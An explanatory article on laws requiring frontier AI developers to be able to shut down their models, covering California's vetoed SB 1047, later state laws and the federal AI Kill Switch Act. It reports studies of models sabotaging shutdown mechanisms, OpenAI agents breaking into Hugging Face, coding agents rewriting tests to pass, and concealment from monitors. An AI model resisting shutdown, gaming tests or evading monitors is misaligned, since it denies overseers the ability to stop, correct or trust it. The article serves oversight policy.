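# Laws requiring frontier AI developers to be able to shut down their systems

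## What can be shut down, and who can do it

Since 2024, American lawmakers have proposed requiring frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to keep a working means of shutting their models down. The California Legislature passed this requirement in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually cited as SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it that September. A federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), followed in the U.S. Congress on July 23, 2026, and has not become law. "Kill switch" is the popular name for any required means of shutdown, but neither bill describes a physical switch, and a frontier model is not a single machine that a switch could turn off.

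### Models, copies and agents

A model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. California's SB 1047 defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Training is the expensive part of making a model. Both American texts cover only models that took more than $100 million worth of computing to make.

Inference means running the finished model to produce answers or actions. It continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model, and it can happen in many places at once because the model's weights can be copied like any other file. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

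Many developers keep their models' weights private and sell hosted access. Customers send requests over the internet to machines that hold the weights and receive only the answers, so whoever runs those machines can refuse any request. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. Requests to those copies don't go through the developer, so it can't refuse them.

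A user with a copy of a model can fine-tune it, which adjusts its weights by training it on more data, or combine it with other software without changing the weights. SB 1047 used the word "derivative" for the results of both, and for unmodified copies.

An AI agent is a model joined to a program that acts on the model's output. In an example from the legal scholar Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), the model only outputs a request to send an email, and whether the email is sent depends on the program that holds the mail account. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "affordances" for the resources and opportunities an agent has for affecting the world, such as that mail account. An agent's "permissions" are the authorizations that let it use those affordances, for instance with or without a person's approval.

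Telling a model to stop is a weak control. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs for certain models. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that take priority over the user's. These setups were contrived, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted about 16% of the time. But a model's resistance has no effect until the program acts on it, and the program is ordinary software. A person can revoke the program's passwords, close its accounts or cut its connection whatever the model produces.

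### Three meanings of "kill switch"

A shutdown law can require a firm to be able to stop its system, require the firm to stop it under stated conditions, or give a public authority the power to order the firm to stop it. A legislature can enact any of these provisions without the others, and most have enacted none. Of the forty AI-governance instruments that Perez surveyed, which range from statutes to company policies, seven contain a binding requirement of any of the three kinds.

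The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for shutdown among providers, users and regulators. The provider of a high-risk system must build in a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The organization using the system must suspend that use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Although no public authority may operate the stop button, regulators can restrict a product or recall it from the market.

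The American proposals differ on who decides when to act. SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to shut down its system, write down the conditions under which it would do so, and follow that document, so the developer would have chosen its own conditions. The bill in the U.S. Congress also requires the ability to shut down, but it lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order action after a defined incident and does not plainly oblige a firm to act before then. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Congressman Lieu, likewise lists the developer's ability and the government's graduated response as separate items. A person who supports "a kill switch" may therefore be supporting a technical capability, a rule for how companies behave, or a new federal power, and the objections to each are different.

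### From one account to the power supply

A developer can also stop a model partly or completely. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on cybersecurity practice to list what a developer can do about a model already in use, from blocking one user to destroying the model. O'Brien and colleagues meant the list as a set of options, several of which a developer could apply together. The federal bill also uses the term "deployment corrections" for its own graduated measures.

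**Suspending an account** stops one customer and leaves the service running for everyone else. The same person may return under another name, and people who reach the model through somebody else's application are harder to identify. A firm can also target a group of users only if it can tell who belongs to it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic, a frontier developer, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone.

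**Cutting tool or network access** removes the agent's browser, email account or ability to run code. The model keeps generating text, and the program keeps running and may retry, switch to another tool or route the task through a different channel. Cutting one tool therefore restricts the agent much less than cutting the whole connection.

**Developers can slow the service** by capping requests or tool calls per hour. A cap limits how much harm the system can do in a given time and gives people a chance to investigate, but it doesn't stop the system completely. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a developer raises its hourly limit. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become practical, and some users use them for political destabilization and the theft of trade secrets. The developer then restores the cap for everyone except safety-critical customers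 approved in advance.

**Stopping inference** means that the model no longer answers. Instructions it has already issued may still be carried out, because the agent's program runs separately from the model. The weights remain intact, so the model can be restarted later. A stop that covers only paying customers can miss dangerous internal use. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test of the models' hacking abilities, so suspending every customer would not have stopped them. This is also the first step at which stopping can itself do serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown will break applications built on the model, which could cause deaths in some industries. They want developers to arrange fallbacks beforehand, either a less capable system or human operators.

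**Halting a training run** prevents a new model from being finished but leaves every existing model running. It is hard to rank by severity because it interrupts no customers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats limits on training, inference and post-training (later modification of a trained model) as separate capacities because limits on training are less useful once a dangerous system exists.

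**Cutting the power** stops everything on the affected machines, including unrelated work, but copies of the system in other buildings keep running. A sudden loss of power may also corrupt the logs that investigators need to reconstruct what happened. O'Brien and colleagues place decommissioning beyond this step, which can mean deleting the model or physically destroying equipment. The federal bill, by contrast, would require a firm under a shutdown order to preserve the weights and the telemetry, the automatic record of the system's operation.

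Shutting down the system at any step does not undo what it has already done. The messages it sent and the payments it made still stand, and a record it changed in someone else's database stays changed until a person finds and corrects it. Perez calls these effects the blind spot of stopping.

### One model in five places

Suppose a developer trains one model, and a year later it is running in five places. The first is the developer's own data center. The developer controls the weights, the software and the machines there, so it can take every measure on the ladder itself, and "shut it down" means roughly what a layperson would expect.

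The second copy runs on computers the developer rents from a cloud provider. The developer can still stop inference through its own software. The cloud provider can also switch off the machines without the developer's help, if it knows which ones are running the copy.

The third runs on the hosted service of another company, which has the weights under license and serves its own customers. That company can stop inference at once. The developer may have no technical control and may have to rely on its contract. O'Brien and colleagues therefore urge developers to be careful with partners who have access to the weights, and to make sure their agreements give them the right to impose restrictions.

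In the fourth case, a customer has built an agent that calls the model over the internet. The customer can shut down the agent's program, which leaves the model available to everyone else. If the developer instead stops answering the program's requests, the program keeps running with its earlier tool calls still pending, and the customer may be able to switch it to another vendor's model. Each website or service the agent acts on can also block it.

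The fifth is a copy that someone downloaded after the developer published the weights or a thief leaked them. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because they consider the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to monitoring or restricting computing in data centers, but they give the same task on consumer computers their lowest rating, which is for measures that lack a working prototype or that nobody has fully defined.

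| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own machines | The developer | Copies held elsewhere |
| Rented cloud | The developer, through its software; the cloud provider, by switching off machines | Copies on other clouds |
| Another company's hosted service | The hosting company; the developer only if its contract or technical access allows | The developer's own service and all other hosts |
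| Inside a customer's agent | The customer stops the program; whoever hosts the model stops its answers; outside services can block the agent | Whichever half nobody stopped, and actions already under way |
| Downloaded copy | Whoever holds the copy or runs the computer it is on | Every other download |

California's SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". This would have covered copies on the developer's own machines and very probably those on cloud servers it rented, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Whether it would have covered a licensed copy on another company's service depends on how a court would have read "controlled".

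### First responders and a lead responder

Almost every row of the table names a different party, and the person who notices trouble may not be among them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, lists three assumptions behind the simple case for an off switch: someone identifies the dangerous activity in time, the activity is in components people can reach, and interrupting it does not create a worse hazard. On that account, a usable plan has to settle what to stop, who can authorize the stop, and which functions must continue by other means.

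A first responder is whoever can act first on an incident, whether or not they have a legal duty to do so. In July 2026, the first responder was Hugging Face, the victim. It detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could defend its own systems but could not shut down the model behind the attack.

A lead responder is the public body with authority to direct and coordinate everyone responding. The United States has not clearly given anyone that job for AI. Executive Order 14,409, signed in June 2026, assigns AI security tasks to five senior officials, including the Secretary of Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director, but Perez points out that it does not name a lead.

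A lead would be most needed in incidents involving loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Definitions of loss of control vary in whether they include incidents that a shutdown could still end. One that Stix and colleagues collected, from the research organization RAND, does include them, because it covers any failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Another, from a 2025 consensus document on research priorities drawn up in Singapore, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and by then the switches in the table have presumably failed or come too late.

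A shutdown duty would ensure that a frontier developer can shut down the copies of its system that it controls. It would not give the developer authority over a cloud provider, a rival's hosted service or a customer's agent, and it would not establish whom the victim of an attack should call. Supporters of relying on private firms can answer that those parties can already shut down their own systems, have strong reasons to do so, and can reach one another faster than an agency could. The remaining question is whether, once firms can stop their own systems, a public body is still needed to decide which copies to stop and in what order, and to compel unwilling companies to comply.

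## California's vetoed full-shutdown duty and the state laws that followed

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 left the decision to shut down a model to its developer. Developers would have had to report serious incidents to the state Attorney General, but no official could have ordered an emergency stop. Senator Scott Wiener's original bill had a wider shutdown duty and gave the state a larger role in emergencies, but lawmakers cut back both before the final votes.

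### What a developer had to have ready

A developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model, and a full shutdown included stopping the training run. A covered model had to have cost more than $100 million and taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and needed its own shutdown capability. The developer's duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

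The bill set no time limit for "promptly", named no shutdown mechanism and required no drill. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to a late version of the text, lists among the bill's important points that developers could choose how to carry out a full shutdown. This spared lawmakers from writing engineering details that would soon become outdated, but the Attorney General might have had to argue in court about whether a shutdown was prompt enough. The most likely check was the outside audit that each developer would have had to commission every year from January 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency was to write the rules for auditors and might have included a test of the shutdown capability.

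The bill also required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, defined as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state. Lawmakers added the clause after June. It addresses the danger that services built on a model will fail when the model is shut down, but does not specify what a developer should do about it. Suppose a power utility depends on a model that attackers are also using to break into a bank. The developer could stop the model at once, or wait an hour while the utility switched to a backup. Either choice would have satisfied the clause if the developer had weighed the risk.

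The bill required a developer's "safety and security protocol", a written plan for managing the model's risks, to include a detailed description of the conditions for a shutdown. The plan had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the company had met them. The company had to follow the plan as written and make senior staff responsible for compliance. If a developer promised in its plan to shut down any model caught copying its own weights to an outside server, it would have broken the law by keeping such a model running.

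Since developers wrote their own conditions, they could have written weak ones. Three provisions discouraged this. Each developer had to publish its protocol, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. The Attorney General could demand the unredacted version. A court could compare the protocol with those of developers of comparably powerful models when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer could still loosen its conditions if it published the revised protocol within 30 days of a material change.

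### A separate switch for the computing cluster

SB 1047 placed a second shutdown duty on operators of large computing clusters, often cloud providers. The duty applied to clusters with very fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, the smallest such cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model covered.

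The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The operator then had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the machines for. It also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using "to train or operate models under the customer's control". This duty was broader than the developer's in one respect, because it was not limited to covered models. If a company had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on an enormous rented cluster, the operator would have had to be able to shut it down, even though the model's original developer could not. The duty would not have applied if the customer had rented only a few machines to run the same model, because it would have used too little computing.

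The bill did not require operators to write down when they would use this capability. The February draft had called for a shutdown capability "in the event of an emergency", but the Assembly's amendments removed those words without adding another condition. On rented machines, the bill gave two companies the means to shut a model down, so that if one failed, the other could still act. But it did not specify when the operator should act, or what either company should do if they disagreed. The case for relying on cloud providers depends partly on what they can see of their customers' work and whether they would act on it.

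### From "all copies" to copies the developer controls

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (State of California, 2024). That version defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer and storage device in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The draft did not say whether "a person" meant the developer, which would limit the duty to the developer's own and rented machines, or anyone, which would require the developer to have a way to stop copies on strangers' computers.

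The broader reading soon appeared in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April 2 hearing. The staff called the requirement a "kill switch" and described it as the ability to stop a model and all its copies and derivatives on all computers and storage devices, leaving out the words about custody and control. If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody knows how to provide that ability except by building some form of remote control into the model itself, which anyone with the file could try to remove.

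By early June Wiener had narrowed the definition to machines held by the original developer or by a cluster operator. He had also added an exception for models released under a license that the licensor did not grant "on a discretionary basis" or negotiate separately. The exception seems aimed at open-source licenses, which offer everyone the same terms. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient. It argued that the bill would impede open release because developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be held responsible for uses they could not control.

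The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered that complaint at its June 18 hearing. Its staff explained the proposed changes in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, and the requirement would no longer cover derivatives outside the developer's control. The staff wrote that people who downloaded open models could "rest easy" because the files would not contain a kill switch.

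| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop | Which models needed the capability |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, as introduced | The model and all copies and derivatives on machines that "a person" held or rented | Those whose developer could not certify them as safe |
| June 5, as amended | The same, on machines of the original developer or a cluster operator, except under standard open licenses | Those without an exemption for limited danger |
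| June 18, committee text | Training; the covered model; derivatives the developer controlled | All covered models |
| August, as passed | Training; the covered model and derivatives, if the developer controlled them | All covered models |

In the June text, the words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to "a covered model". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the committee's intention to exempt copies outside a developer's control was clear enough. But an opponent could still argue that a downloaded copy was also a covered model and had to be shut down. The final text applied the words to both.

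The committee narrowed which copies of a model the shutdown duty covered, but it extended the duty to more models. Under the earlier drafts, a developer that could certify that a model lacked dangerous capabilities did not need to be able to shut it down. The Chamber of Commerce had objected that developers would have to make this judgment before training, when there was no model to test. The committee removed the exemption, so the duty applied to every covered model. Its staff thought it made little sense to assume that models above a certain size were risky and then exempt some of them entirely.

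Another late change looks like a mistake. The June text treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative as long as the fine-tuning stayed below the threshold for a new covered model. The August text added that the fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that a developer had fine-tuned for $1 million was not a derivative, and the developer might have argued that a full shutdown did not include it. A court could have avoided this odd result by treating the copy as the covered model itself. The unsigned summary defines a derivative as a copy or a modified version, which is probably what lawmakers meant.

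### Whether critics accepted the answer

The revised wording answered the complaint that nobody can switch off a published model. The unsigned summary states that the shutdown duty does not cover released copies held by others.

The Chamber also objected to the bill's liability provisions, which kept much of their scope. Developers had to take reasonable care to keep covered models and their derivatives from causing critical harm, which covered mass-casualty weapons attacks and other disasters on that scale. They could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause such harm. Neither provision was limited to derivatives the developer controlled. The bill did not require developers to be able to shut down open models after publishing them, so it affected those models mainly through the decision to publish. Anyone who thought developers should not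 be liable for what strangers did with published weights still had reason to oppose the bill after the shutdown clause changed.

Some opponents kept attacking the kill switch by name, or at least did not withdraw the attack. In *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership*, the trade association NetChoice argued that nobody would develop open-source AI if competitors could shut down their work, and that a system might go dark "at the whims of a regulator". The post is undated, so it may have been aimed at an earlier draft. The concern about competitors makes some sense under the February wording, since the developer of an original model might have needed the power to stop everything built on it. It does not apply to the final text, which did not require developers to be able to shut down copies that others had downloaded. Neither version let a regulator shut down a system at whim,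 because the state had to go to court.

NetChoice also argued that a business that builds a product on a hosted model can lose the product when the developer stops the model. The amendment did not address this. Developers already have this power, as supporters could point out, and SB 1047 would only have made them keep it in working order. But a developer might well have used the power more often if it had written down its conditions for a shutdown and faced legal consequences for ignoring them.

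### What a missing switch would have cost

The bill capped civil penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. Salaries and other development costs did not count toward that figure. The bill covered models trained from scratch only if the computing cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalties for their developers started at about $10 million and $30 million. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

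These penalties would have applied only from January 2026, and only to a violation that killed or injured someone, harmed or stole property, or constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The violation itself had to cause the harm or constitute the risk. If a model caused a disaster in ten minutes, a developer could have argued that its lack of a shutdown capability made no difference because nobody would have stopped the model in time anyway. The Attorney General would have had a better case if the harm had gone on for days while engineers looked for a way to stop it. He might also have argued that running a dangerous model without any means of stopping it was an imminent risk, although the bill did not say whether that would be enough.

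A developer that lacked the capability, but had caused no harm and posed no imminent threat of it, therefore owed no fine. The Attorney General could instead seek an injunction ordering the developer to build the capability. Because the bill required the capability before training began, he could presumably also ask the court to halt training until the developer had it. The bill also let him recover attorney's fees and any other relief the court thought appropriate. Damages were available too, but a plaintiff would have trouble showing a loss if nobody had yet needed to shut the system down.

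The February bill did almost the reverse. It let the Attorney General recover the 10 and 30 percent penalties for any violation, harmful or not, but restricted injunctions to cases of harm or imminent risk. Under the August version, he could seek an injunction at any time but a large fine only after something had gone wrong. The later arrangement has some merit for a shutdown duty, because the purpose is to get the switch built and a court order does that more directly than a fine, though it gives developers less reason to act before anybody sues.

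The bill set smaller penalties for cluster operators than for developers. An operator without the required shutdown capability could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. The Attorney General did not have to show any harm, so a cloud provider could be fined just for lacking the capability, while a developer could not. However, $50,000 is a trivial sum for a large cloud company.

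Enforcement depended on the Attorney General learning of violations. Under the bill, besides commissioning the annual audit, a developer had to send him a statement of compliance within 30 days of first releasing or using a covered model, and then every year while the model remained in use. Its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the statement. Employees could report violations to him, and the developer could not retaliate.

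### Nobody to give the order

SB 1047 did not let the Attorney General or any other official order a shutdown directly; the Attorney General had to seek an order from a court. The February draft listed a full shutdown, and the deletion of a model and its weights, among the orders a judge could make. The final text dropped the list and relied on injunctions and the court's general power to grant relief, which probably still allowed an order to stop a model. Even an urgent application needs evidence, a filing and a judge, and in a fast-moving incident the developer would usually hold most of the evidence.

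The developer would have had to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. The term covered a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, the theft or escape of weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorized use to cause critical harm. An event counted only if it also demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. In most categories, critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so many smaller failures would have gone unreported.

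A three-day deadline is reasonable for an investigator who wants a reliable account, but poorly suited to limiting the damage. The reporting clause did not require the Attorney General to do anything once the report arrived, and it did not require the developer to stop the model in the meantime.

Earlier drafts gave the state a more active role. Wiener's February bill would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to receive incident reports and appoint a committee to advise the Governor on when to proclaim a state of emergency. The Division would also have described which kinds of AI events would probably amount to such an emergency and what the Governor could order in response. The Assembly committee's June text kept these provisions. By the end of August, the bill no longer included the Division and sent incident reports to the Attorney General instead. The unsigned summary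 lists three duties for the Government Operations Agency, which took over some of the Division's work: adjusting the computing thresholds, regulating audits and issuing voluntary safety guidance.

The removed provisions would have put the people who received incident reports in the same office as those planning for an AI emergency. They would not have created a lead responder, because the Division could advise the Governor but could not command anyone. The version that reached the Governor sent the reports to a law office that relied mainly on lawsuits, and left emergency planning to the state's existing arrangements.

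### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting to how it chose the models it regulated. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) summarized the bill as requiring developers and computing providers to adopt "certain safeguards and policies" and did not mention shutdown, kill switches or open models.

Newsom thought that a threshold based on cost and computing power would give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where and how people used a model. It would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, which he thought the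 bill lacked.

Those objections apply to the whole bill, including the shutdown duty. If Newsom was right about small models and context, the duty would have missed some of the systems that most needed an off switch and required one for large systems that did nothing risky. Both criticisms are reasons to change which models the duty covers, but neither implies that developers should be free to run models they cannot stop. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also accepted that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

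Newsom may have had reasons he did not give. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) suggests one, the industry's opposition. The same article described the duty as applying to models that companies "directly control", so the narrower scope had reached the general press by then. Still, Newsom did not write that he rejected kill switches, and anyone who cites the veto as a rejection of them is reading that into it.

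### What the later state laws left out

Three states have since approved laws on frontier models. Wiener followed SB 1047 with a lighter bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Newsom signed in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the three laws with SB 1047 and five other frameworks and finds that none of the three contains SB 1047's kill switch. A bill pending in Michigan also lacks it.

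SB 1047 set no threshold at which a model had to stop, and a developer had to act only on conditions it had written itself. The duty was therefore milder than CSIS suggests when it describes a requirement to shut models down if they exceeded certain risk thresholds. Later lawmakers dropped even this milder requirement. CSIS counts the kill switch among SB 1047's most controversial provisions, finds that it had little support among stakeholders, and says that such lawmaking reflects stakeholders' views, including feedback from AI companies. Rewriting the definition in 2024 may have met the technical complaint about open models, but it evidently did not win the provision much support.

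California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also omit SB 1047's requirement that operators of computing clusters, such as cloud providers, be able to cut off a customer's frontier model. SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, computing providers and auditors, whereas the two later laws place them only on developers.

The newer laws all require each developer to write, follow and publish a safety framework, assess the model's risks and take measures to reduce them. CSIS says such a framework must at a minimum include measures to intervene rapidly when risk becomes unacceptable. This requirement is the closest the newer laws come to a shutdown duty. A developer could meet it by promising to shut the model down, but it could instead promise to restrict some users or remove a tool. Outside evaluation, which gives an independent expert a chance to examine whether the promised measures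 work, is mandatory in Illinois but optional under SB 53 and RAISE.

RAISE and SB 53 both keep SB 1047's requirement that developers report incidents. RAISE also keeps its 72-hour deadline, while SB 53 sets different deadlines depending on the incident's severity. SB 53 sends reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, rather than to the Attorney General, as SB 1047 would have. An emergency agency is a more natural recipient than a prosecutor if the aim is to contain an incident, but SB 53 does not give the office the power to order a developer to stop a model or require developers to show the office that they could stop one.

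## The federal AI Kill Switch Act and other powers to order a shutdown

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. The bill would revive SB 1047's shutdown duty, which the states were dropping, and would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

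Lieu's office posted a draft of the bill dated July 13. Congress's official record lists the introduced version under the same long title, and an automated summary of that version gives the same thresholds, deadlines and penalties as the draft. The two versions therefore probably differ only in wording, if at all, although a few words in the definitions could change what the bill covers.

Several news reports differ from the bill's text. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a power to shut down models that the government "deems too dangerous", but the Secretary must first find that an incident defined in the bill has happened. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gave the maximum penalty as $20 million per violation, but it is $20 million for each day of a violation. Roll Call's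 *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, would determine which incidents count. In the draft, Congress defines the incidents, and CISA may revise only the definitions of covered companies and covered technology.

### Which companies and systems the bill covers

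The $100 million computing threshold is based on American cloud prices, so having unusually cheap data centers doesn't help a company stay under it. The bill counts computing used to develop a system, whereas SB 1047 counted only training, so the total might include failed experiments. The definition also covers software that uses AI to act autonomously, so it includes agents as well as the models inside them.

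To be covered, a company must operate such a system, or one that incorporates it, and offer the technology to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also together have taken in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, points out that this definition is broader than those in the state laws because it includes companies that build systems on a frontier model. She expects the revenue test to exempt almost everyone except the major developers and the first layer of system builders.

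The revenue test is loosely drafted, because revenue "from such technology" could mean revenue from a single model or from all of a developer's covered models. If it means a single model, a developer that earned $10 billion from its current models in 2026 and released a far more capable one in March 2027 would not be covered for the new model until 2028, since that model earned nothing in 2026. A court would more likely count revenue from all the covered models, because the other reading exempts every company's newest work. Even so, a start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold very little would fall outside the bill, however dangerous its model.

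CISA could close that gap, because the bill instructs it to revise both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to weigh the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work affects national security, and how developers make their weights available. The bill doesn't limit how far CISA may move the two thresholds, so the figures in the statute might apply for only three months. The bill fixes one exemption, for organizations that operate or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

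### Four abilities and a 15-day report

The shutdown duty would also take effect through a CISA rule, due within the same 90 days. The rule must require each covered company to be able to stop inference, terminate users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. The bill does not specify how shutting down differs from stopping inference. Shutting down might mean also closing the agent software around a model, or switching off the machines.

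Slowing a system down is not among the four, although the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), lists throttling first. Throttling appears in a separate list of measures that CISA must consider when it writes the rule, along with disabling one of a system's capabilities and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. CISA does not have to require any of these measures. It must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure.

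CISA has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so this engineering guidance could arrive three months after the binding rule. The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown or prove beforehand that one would work, though CISA might add a test to the rule. It also does not require them to write down when they would use the capability, a requirement that was the main safeguard in SB 1047. Nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might never learn how well the shutdown capabilities work.

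A company that broke the rule could owe up to $2 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, even if it had caused no harm. The maximum daily penalty is more than a company that only just met the revenue test would earn from the technology in a day. Minor violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovering them.

The rule must also require a report within 15 days of a company's becoming aware of a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

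- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

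Only the entry on unintended conduct requires any harm. The sabotage entry does not require the AI to misbehave, since an employee who ignored a lawful shutdown instruction would arguably have interfered with the shutdown. The last entry is extremely broad. Coding agents told to fix a bug sometimes rewrite the test so that the broken program passes. Read literally, the entry covers this as pursuit of an unintended goal, and the developer would have to report it to Homeland Security. Companies would either send CISA thousands of trivial reports or adopt their own narrower reading and report only what they considered serious.

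### An order from the first finding to the court

Suppose a bank calls CISA because an AI agent is transferring customers' money to accounts nobody recognizes. The bank has established that the agent runs on a covered developer's model.

The Secretary must first determine, acting through CISA's director, that a covered incident has occurred. The bill sets no standard of proof and no deadline for this determination. If the developer won't cooperate, CISA can subpoena documents and testimony, though this is unlikely to be quick. The Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither can veto the decision, but the bill makes no exception to the consultation requirement if one of them is unavailable.

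If the Secretary signs an order at three that afternoon, it must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It may require any of the four actions or, presumably, a milder one such as a cap on transactions. Suspending one customer's account might be enough in this case, but if the agent has spread to many accounts, the Secretary could order the developer to stop the model.

The developer must then, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify operators and users as far as it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Keeping the weights lets investigators study the model and makes a shutdown under this bill reversible. The phrase "as soon as practicable" applies to those three tasks and not expressly to the shutdown, so it would be wise for the Secretary to specify in the order the hour by which the model must be shut down. If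 one of the users is behind the thefts, notifying users could warn that person.

Once the developer confirms, CISA must verify the claim through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. The bill sets no deadline for this either. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the finding, the actions ordered and the company involved.

The developer has until three on Wednesday, 48 hours after the order, to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the petition arrives at the last minute, the Secretary has until the following Monday to decide. If she doesn't respond by then, the bill treats the petition as denied. The developer can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, if it files within 60 days of the order. The bill does not say that going to court suspends the order, but it leaves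 in place the power federal appeals courts generally have to suspend an agency's order while they review it. A developer with a strong case would probably go straight to court.

Ignoring the order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day, again only after notice and a hearing. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford the penalty for quite a while. The stronger threat is an injunction, which the Attorney General can seek from a district court if the Secretary refers the matter.

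The order has no expiry date. The bill does not require the Secretary to review it after a set period, or specify what a developer must do to have it lifted. A company that has fixed the fault may therefore have to rely on the Secretary's discretion to restart its product.

### Training runs, unreleased models and other companies' clouds

Unlike SB 1047, H.R. 9917 does not mention training. A half-finished model may not yet have used $100 million of computing, and none of the four required abilities clearly applies to it. CISA could argue that "shut down" covers stopping a training run, citing the bill's reference to throttling "compute allocation". Its argument would be stronger for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because making those attempts is inference. The developer would probably win a dispute over ordinary training on text.

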